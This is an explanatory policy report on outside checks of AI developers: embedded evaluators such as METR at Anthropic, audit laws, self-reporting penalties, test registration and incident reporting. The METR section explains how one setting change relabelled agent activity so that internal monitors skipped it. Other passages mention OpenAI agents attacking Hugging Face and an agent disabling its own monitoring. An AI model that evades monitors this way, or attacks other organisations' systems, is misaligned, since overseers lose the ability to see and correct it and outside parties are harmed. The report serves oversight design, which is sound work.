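An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its staff, systems and records. Outside assessors usually test a nearly finished model through a remote connection shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late for dangers that arise while the developer is using the model internally, and reveal little about the developer's monitoring and procedures. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the 2026 agent incidents support its argument. OpenAI never meant to release the main model that attacked Hugging Face, so a pre-release test would not have taken place.

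The terms of embedding determine whether it narrows the information gap. The table lists Charnock and colleagues' main recommendations and the drawbacks they acknowledge.

| Question | Recommendation | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators see? | The same systems, staff and documents as the developer's own risk assessors, with reasons for any refusal | Trade secrets could leak |
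| How long do they stay? | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents | They may grow too close to the people they assess |
| What keeps them independent? | They disclose conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties, and take no payment that depends on their findings | Few experts have no past connection with a developer |
| Who controls the report? | The evaluator, although the developer can remove narrowly defined sensitive information | Disputes over what is sensitive could delay publication |
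| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every three months | The details could expose weaknesses, and developers may be less willing to take part |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board | Either may be unwilling to act |

Evaluators can check what they learn from each of the three kinds of access against the other two. For example, a document might describe a monitoring system that covers every agent, an engineer might mention an exception, and a test could show how large the exception is. Access to staff also gives evaluators unwritten knowledge, which matters because companies sometimes avoid recording risks. But employees may become more guarded when an evaluator is in the room, or move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

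Companies can better protect their secrets by giving evaluators company laptops, logging what they open, and forbidding them to take copies away. They can also ask evaluators to wait before joining a competitor, as some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an employee who can move straight to a rival.

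The recommendations on payment deal with only part of the conflict of interest that Gujarat's reform addressed. A fee that does not depend on the findings removes the most obvious incentive to please the developer, but an evaluator that hopes for another year's work still has a reason to do so. Charnock and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest rotating evaluators and having colleagues outside the developer review the findings, but they do not propose that anyone other than the developer choose or pay the evaluator. Rotation also has a drawback, because each new team has to learn the developer's systems.

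Publishing more of an assessment's findings informs outsiders but makes developers less willing to take part. One option is an exit clause that lets a developer block the findings but still allows the evaluator to announce that the assessment took place. This might attract reluctant companies, but the blocked reports would probably include the ones outsiders most needed to see. Because of the announcement, everyone would at least know that findings existed and could learn something from the developer's decision to block them. But an announcement without findings can also mislead people if they take the developer's participation as a sign that its safeguards are good.

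Developers also worry about lawsuits. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that invites evaluators in could therefore create evidence against itself, a risk that a competitor can avoid by refusing. Charnock and colleagues think developers will largely have to accept this risk, because an assessment that could not uncover anything embarrassing would offer little assurance.

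### METR at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of an AI developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity, so the monitoring skipped it. METR thought someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have been very unlikely to spot this flaw. It also found that the activity of some helper agents went unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours.

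These findings are good evidence that access can reveal faults that a remote test would miss. However, they come from one person looking at a few systems, so they do not show how many other faults remained. METR's public report did not describe an agreed procedure for cases where Anthropic declined to fix something. METR's later investigation at OpenAI was also narrow, covering a single incident.

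In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators with ongoing access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators employee-like access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

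METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. METR may describe the kind of material removed and say whether it agrees with the removal, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This is a clear improvement on the OpenAI investigation, where OpenAI had much wider rights to redact.

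Other evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and METR was the only evaluator at the highest level in October. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without permission but see less. Those at the lowest, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. A supervisor should therefore ask which level a favourable report came from before relying on it, because Anthropic can block publication of unfavourable reports at the lowest level.

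Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He noted that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, get whole teams of resident examiners. The investigation at OpenAI supports his concern, because its three investigators had to rely on an AI model to analyse the records of one incident. Gujarat's inspectors faced a similar problem. A small team could find a good deal if it knows where to look, and working alongside the staff should help it learn this.

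According to press reports in mid-October, OpenAI had so far only promised its version. Its invitation to METR in July shows that it can admit outsiders quickly after an attack, but a standing team could look for weaknesses before an attack happens.

### Auditors under the new laws and the White House accord

Embedded evaluators work by invitation, but Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" (quoted in Charnock et al.). The audits are due to start in 2028. California lawmakers considered two other approaches in 2025. As introduced, AB 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors and let people report misconduct by registered auditors, while SB 813 would let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm from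 their models.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord also covers internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker examines |
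|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Emissions on days arranged in advance |
| Gujarat, new rules | The researchers, at random | A central fund | The same, with surprise back-checks |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's criteria rule out financial dependence on the company | Internal systems, staff and records |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Presumably the developer | Whether the developer complies with the law's safety requirements |
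| California SB 813, as introduced | The developer, from licensed bodies | Presumably the developer | Whether the developer meets the licensed body's standards |
| White House accord | Apparently the company | Presumably the company | Apparently for each company and its auditor to settle |

Illinois's audits resemble Gujarat's old system in that firms choose and pay their own auditors. The law requires these audits, unlike METR's access to Anthropic, but a developer that dislikes its auditor can apparently hire another the following year. An audit of compliance is also narrower than an investigation of risk, so a developer that made only vague promises in its safety framework could pass by keeping them.

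AB 1405 would create a register of auditors and a complaints system. The register would make it easier to notice an auditor whose clients always do well, and employees could use the complaints system to report an auditor that skipped its tests. Gujarat's experience suggests that these measures would not be enough. The state already certified its auditors and could remove those who cheated, but this threat had little effect until somebody repeated the measurements. The register also would not require any developer to undergo an audit.

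SB 813 would give developers a reason to seek certification, but the licensed bodies that certify them might compete for their business by lowering standards. The attorney general could revoke a body's licence, though only after finding out that its standards had slipped. The most direct way to find out would be to have independent assessors repeat some of the body's assessments.

It also matters who receives the findings. Gujarat's auditors reported to the regulator, which could order a plant to close. METR writes for the public, so a supervisor gets the same redacted report as everyone else unless it can demand more. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators should eventually be able to send a largely unredacted report to a government body if a developer's management and board fail to deal with a serious danger. They expect this to be hard to negotiate while assessments remain voluntary,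 since a developer that fears the report can refuse to let the evaluator in. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself.

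## Getting firms to look and to report: penalties, protection and advance commitments

Audits and inspections reveal only part of what a firm knows, so supervisors also depend on the firm to look for dangers and report what it finds. Firms often expect to lose money by doing either. Supervisors can penalize a firm less for an omission it admits than for one they discover themselves. They can also require tests, make firms name those tests in advance, and protect people who report problems.

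### Lower penalties for owning up

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that a company that cares only about average costs will report itself if the penalty for doing so is no higher than the full fine multiplied by the chance of discovery. Suppose a company has left a bad test result out of a report, the fine is $1 million, and supervisors discover one such omission in ten. Silence then costs the company $100,000 on average, so it would save money by confessing and paying $95,000.

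The discount hardly weakens deterrence, because a company deciding whether to omit the result already expected to pay only $100,000. It also lets the supervisor learn of an omission that it would otherwise have missed nine times in ten.

Confessions also save inspectors' time. An agency might oversee 1,000 firms, 300 of which have left something out, and examine one firm in ten. If all 300 confess, the agency can examine the other 700 at the same rate with 70 examinations instead of 100. It still has to examine some firms, because they confess only if silence is risky. If its examiners overlook half the omissions in the files they open, the chance of discovery halves and the penalty for confessing has to halve too.

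Firms face different risks of discovery. A company that puts its risk at 5% expects to lose $50,000 by staying silent and will not pay $95,000 to confess. Cutting the penalty for confessing to $50,000 would persuade it to report, but would also roughly halve the expected cost of an omission for companies that face a 10% risk. Kaplow and Shavell give this as one reason why some violators stay silent. Others underestimate the fine or the chance of discovery, or don't know they have broken a rule. Kaplow and Shavell also thought the discounts in use were often too small to work, though they offered no measurements.

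Private risk data raise a harder problem, because reporting a danger can cost a firm much more than the fine. DuPont, for example, paid far more to its neighbours than to EPA. Suppose that news of the bad result would bring lawsuits and restrictions costing the firm $500,000, whoever revealed it. If the firm stays silent, it has a 10% chance of losing $1.5 million (the $1 million fine plus the $500,000), an average cost of $150,000. Reporting costs it $500,000 even if the supervisor waives the whole fine. To make reporting worthwhile, the supervisor would have to waive the fine for firms that report and either detect one omission in three or raise the fine for silence to $4.5 million.

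By this reasoning, California's SB 53 gives a supervisor little to bargain with, because its maximum penalty is $1 million, the same as in the example.

Kaplow and Shavell argue that the penalty discount for self-reporting should be large when the authorities have little evidence and shrink as they gather more. A firm that reported a problem before anyone asked would pay much less than one that waited for a subpoena. But a generous discount can attract reports of things that were never violations, as probably happened under the EPA's Compliance Audit Program.

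### Penalties that depend on what happens later

A supervisor may not need to prove that a bank lied about its risk if it can penalise the bank for losses much worse than the bank predicted. *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015), a theoretical draft, shows when this works.

Suppose a bank can report itself as safe or risky, and reporting itself as safe saves it 10 a year. A safe bank has large losses in 10% of years and a risky bank in 40%. The supervisor charges 26 to any bank that called itself safe and then had large losses. A risky bank that lied would pay 10.4 a year on average, more than the 10 it saved. A safe bank that called itself safe would pay 2.6 on average and still gain 7.4, so both banks do best by reporting honestly.

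This fails when the two banks differ only in their chance of a disaster, say 0.1% a year for the safe bank and 1% for the risky one. The charge would have to exceed 1,000 to deter the risky bank from lying, and the disaster that exposed the lie would also leave the bank unable to pay.

Colliard considers several remedies, all of them expensive. The government could rescue only the failing banks that had reported high risk. If it rules out rescues, the supervisor could require so much capital that a bank would still be solvent when the evidence arrived, or make it profitable for banks to report high risk.

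He also warns that a leverage ratio, a minimum level of capital that does not depend on reported risk, can backfire. It mainly restricts safe banks, which then lend less. Interest rates rise as a result, so riskier banks have more to gain from understating their risk and lending more. This argument applies only if banks understate risk on purpose, so a leverage ratio may still help against honest mistakes.

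In the version of the paper published four years later, Colliard (2019) emphasises audits of the banks' models. He concludes that, because audits cost money, the supervisor should make capital requirements less sensitive to reported risk than they would otherwise be, so that banks have less to gain from a biased model.

It is hard to penalize AI developers effectively for understating the risk of a catastrophe. If a developer puts the yearly chance at one in 10,000 when it is really one in 100, its estimate will look right in most years because no catastrophe will happen. After a catastrophe, a fine might be far too small to matter, or the company might no longer exist. Penalties will probably work better if they apply to things a supervisor can check before a catastrophe, such as a missing test result.

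Banks also show how penalties perform in practice. *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022), a working paper, studied 17 banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2019. The banks changed their trading-risk models 252 times, and 146 of those changes lowered their capital requirements. At the 11 banks that disclosed amounts, mostly for the later years, looser models reduced required capital by an average of more than $125 million a quarter. Over the whole sample, the penalty for too many exceptions (days when losses exceeded the bank's own estimate) raised required capital by an average of at least $11 million a quarter.

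Sizova concludes that the penalty was negligible for most banks. Judging by her figures, it seems to have been weak mainly because banks seldom had to pay it. The extra charge applied in only about 10% of cases, so where it did apply it must have averaged roughly $110 million, close to what a looser model saved.

It also did little to improve the models. Each additional exception over the past year made a bank about 10 percentage points less likely to revise its model. Among banks already subject to the penalty, revisions were associated with about four times as many exceptions, which Sizova takes as a sign that underreporting continued. Turbulent markets may explain part of this. More training for supervisors seemed to reduce the problem, so the quality of supervision may matter as much as the size of the penalty.

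Sizova also worries that the newest Basel rules halve the extra charge, although it remains the same share of the basic requirement.

### Duties to test

Discounts and fines do not help if a firm has avoided learning anything it would have to report. A duty to test addresses this strategic ignorance, because the firm must test to keep its permission to operate.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, make a theoretical case for such a duty. In their model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or beta test it first on a limited group of users. The developer tests too little because much of the harm falls on other people and because the developer is more optimistic than the rest of society. A tax on expected harm does not fully correct this, since the right tax depends on how optimistic the developer is, which the regulator cannot observe.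 The regulator does better by first deciding whether the system needs a beta test, then using the results to allow or refuse a wider release.

Larger tests give the regulator more information but expose more people. In the model, the chance of an informative result rises with the number of users, but at a decreasing rate. For example, if the chance grows with the square root of the number of users and a million users would guarantee an informative result, then 10,000 users give a 10% chance and 250,000 give 50%.

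Real developers are harder to regulate than those in the model, who don't avoid tests out of fear of the results and can't withhold what a test reveals because it becomes public. A real duty to test would need to come with a duty to hand over the results. It would also have to specify the test in some detail, or a developer could stop after its AI failed a few attempts at a cyberattack.

A beta test requires outside users, so it would miss models that a company uses only internally. Testing can also do harm, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A supervisor that requires dangerous tests should also require the developer to contain them.

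### Registering a test before anyone knows the result

A firm that has to test can still run several tests and report only the best result. Advance registration prevents this by making the firm name each test and its measure of success before it knows the result.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already requires advance commitments from drug companies. They must register the trials they intend to use in an application, along with the exact methods for collecting and analysing the data. Afterwards they must report the results those methods produced and submit the raw data, which the agency's statisticians use for their own analyses. A company therefore cannot quietly drop a failed trial or switch to a measure on which the drug did better.

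*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's record of antidepressant trials with what doctors could read in journals. The trials covered 12 drugs and 12,564 patients. The effect size in the table is the difference between drug and placebo, measured in standard deviations.

| | FDA's record | Medical journals |
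|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 51 |
| Trials with a positive result | 38 (51%) | 48 (94%) |
| Average effect size | 0.31 | 0.41 |

Journals published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA judged positive. Of the other 36, which the FDA judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look successful, and three were published as unsuccessful. Nine of those 11 articles omitted the planned main result, and the other two gave more prominence to a more favorable result. The drugs still beat placebo in the full record, but the published articles exaggerated the average effect by 32%.

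In this case the supervisor had a fuller record than doctors, researchers and patients did. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials for publication or journals had rejected them.

The comparison is good evidence for registration, because the FDA's rules obtained the results of 33 disappointing trials that journals omitted or presented as successes. But the comparison used the FDA's record as its benchmark, so it could not have detected a trial that a company had also hidden from the agency. The FDA could also refuse to approve a drug, and registration might achieve less without that power.

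In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%). For the older drugs, the share of negative trials reported accurately was 11% by the follow-up's count and 8% by the 2008 figures. The average effect size for the newer drugs was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's record, an exaggeration of about 21%.

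Public registration of trials became a requirement in 2005, and a 2007 US law required companies to report results. These rules may have caused the improvement, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, and journals may have been more willing to publish them. Publication still varied by drug, with all four negative trials of vortioxetine appearing in journals but none of the five for vilazodone.

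An AI developer could similarly register which dangerous capabilities it will test for, how many attempts it will allow the model and what result would count as alarming. It could still run unplanned tests, which often reveal unexpected dangers, as long as it reported them as unplanned.

An AI developer could hide rehearsals more easily than a drug company could. A drug trial takes months and hundreds of patients, but a developer can run some tests of a model in an afternoon. It could try them all privately and register only those it knew the model would pass. To prevent this, a supervisor would need access to automatic records of every test run. The EU Code's ten-year record of evaluations partly meets this need.

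### Near misses in aviation

For decades, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others in aviation have been able to send confidential reports of dangerous events to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator, the FAA. Many of the reports describe near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) calls the system the gold standard for voluntary reporting systems run by a body that is not a regulator. People are more willing to trust NASA with their mistakes because it has no power over airlines.

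NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports, and the FAA does not use the reports to punish their senders. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it normally waives the whole fine or licence suspension, as long as the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA can still put the violation on record.

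The reports cannot show how often something happens. If 500 pilots enter the wrong runway in a year and 10% report it, NASA receives 50 reports. If another 500 do so the next year and 20% report it, NASA receives 100, although flying is no more dangerous. Most reports are also one person's unchecked account.

The system is also better at revealing what happens in the cockpit than what a manufacturer keeps in its files. A 737 MAX pilot could have reported that the nose dropped unexpectedly, but would not have known that Boeing had widened the speed range of MCAS. An AI version would have a similar weakness if most reports came from users. Reports from the engineers who watch a model's tests would be more useful to a supervisor.

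### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim examined the reporting systems of nine US industries for lessons about AI: aviation, nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared how the systems work but did not measure which brought in more or better reports.

They found that few systems manage to both teach lessons and hold firms responsible, because people who fear a fine are less willing to volunteer their mistakes. The table shows roughly how the industries tend to separate the two tasks, and its last two rows apply this to AI developers.

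| | Mandatory reports to a regulator | Voluntary reports to another body |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Holding firms responsible | Learning from mistakes |
| What can follow | Orders and penalties | Analysis and shared lessons |
| Closest AI example | Incident reports under SB 53 and the EU's AI Act | A government institute without enforcement powers, such as AISI, could run one |
| Main weakness for AI | A developer may report as little as the law allows | A developer can stay silent |

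Wei and Heim note that a regulator may also avoid seeking incident reports that could make it look ineffective, which is another argument for giving some of the work to a different body.

They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of sources. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories all report harm from pesticides, because no single group sees the whole problem. With AI, a developer may hold an agent's logs while the victim knows what the agent damaged, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

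*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) warns against requiring firms to report everything. Broad or vague duties can overwhelm an agency with poor reports or lead firms to comply only superficially. The paper suggests starting with mandatory reports of narrowly defined, severe events and leaving less serious ones to voluntary reporting.

The 2026 agent incidents show how much the definition of "severe" affects which incidents get reported. California's definition depends mostly on harm, and it did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. An equally narrow rule could instead be based on what the model did. For example, it could require a report whenever a model enters another organisation's systems without permission. Developers could judge this more easily than the risk of a catastrophe, and supervisors would hear of more near misses.

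### Employees who report

Employees who are willing to speak make it riskier for a firm to hide anything. Suppose 20 employees of the company facing the $1 million fine know about the missing result. If each has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, there is a 33% chance that at least one will. Combined with the supervisor's own 10% chance of discovering it, the overall chance that the company is caught rises to about 40%, and the average cost of silence rises from $100,000 to $400,000. The company would then have reason to confess even without much of a discount.

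The firm could also tell fewer employees. If only three know the result, the chance of discovery is about 15%. In practice, employees also do not decide independently, since the dismissal of one may frighten the rest. Protection against retaliation therefore affects everyone who knows the result, including employees who never use that protection.

The EU's AI Office runs a confidential online tool for reports from people with a professional connection to the provider of an AI model. They can remain anonymous and still answer the office's follow-up questions. Such reports could be especially helpful to an agency that can demand almost any relevant document but has to know what to ask for. For example, an engineer could tell the agency that a particular evaluation exists and was missing from a Model Report.

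Anonymity gives less protection when very few people could have known the information. If four engineers ran the evaluation, their employer can probably guess who made the report. European law may also offer little practical help to someone working in San Francisco. There appears to be no public evidence yet of how many useful reports the tool has produced.

Whistleblowers can reveal that a firm skipped a test, but not what the test would have found. They may also misunderstand a danger or see only part of it. Outsiders exposed the main omissions in the bank, DuPont and Boeing cases, so supervisors should not count on employees to reveal such omissions.

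### Who should be able to read the reports

A firm will probably be more candid with a supervisor if its competitors, opposing lawyers and journalists cannot read what it says, but there is little direct evidence of how much. Secrecy has a more obvious drawback, which is that it excludes readers who might notice that something is missing.

Turner and coauthors could show how far the journals had exaggerated because outsiders can obtain the FDA's reviews. Some were on the agency's website, and colleagues had obtained others through freedom-of-information requests. Likewise, the Environmental Working Group could check EPA's files for DuPont's 1981 blood study, but nobody could do the same with developers' confidential reports in California.

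Secrecy can also protect the supervisor from blame. If a firm reports a danger and the supervisor does nothing, outsiders who cannot see the report will not know that the supervisor failed to act. They may even blame the firm for hiding the danger.

In aviation, NASA keeps the identity of people who report incidents secret but publishes accounts of what happened. This would be harder for AI because there are so few leading developers that the details would often identify the company. A supervisor could instead publish the number and type of reports from each developer and keep the sensitive details confidential. Outsiders could then compare these counts with the incidents each developer had announced.

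Some details need more protection than others. Wei and Heim point out that sharing information about security weaknesses can help attackers, while sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning. A report that an agent disabled its own monitoring could therefore be published before the exact method the agent used is disclosed.

### Matching designs to the problem

Each design deals with only some of the ways a firm can shape what its supervisor sees. The table includes Gujarat's audits for comparison.

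| Design | What it addresses | Strength of the evidence | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower penalties for self-reporting | Withholding results and reporting late | Moderate: clear theory, but EPA's programme is hard to interpret | Fails if lawsuits or restrictions cost much more than the fine |
| Penalties when losses contradict a firm's estimates | Estimates that understate risk | Moderate: theory, and bank data showing that weak penalties fail | Cannot deter firms that a disaster would bankrupt |
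| Duties to test | Not looking | Limited: mainly theory | Expense, delay and possible harm from the test |
| Advance registration of tests | Choosing among results or measures | Fairly strong for drugs, though not from an experiment | Firms can secretly rehearse cheap tests |
| Confidential near-miss reports | Withholding mistakes that caused no harm | Limited: long use in aviation, but little measurement of its effect | Cannot show how often events happen |
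| Whistleblower channels | Withholding results and restricting access to staff | Limited | Retaliation, and reports based on partial knowledge |
| Public counts with confidential details | Favourable summaries and supervisors that fail to act | Limited: individual cases in which public records exposed omissions | Firms may be less candid |
| Randomly assigned auditors with back-checks | False readings by auditors whom the firm chooses and pays | Strong for factories: a randomised experiment | Needs measurements that someone else can repeat |
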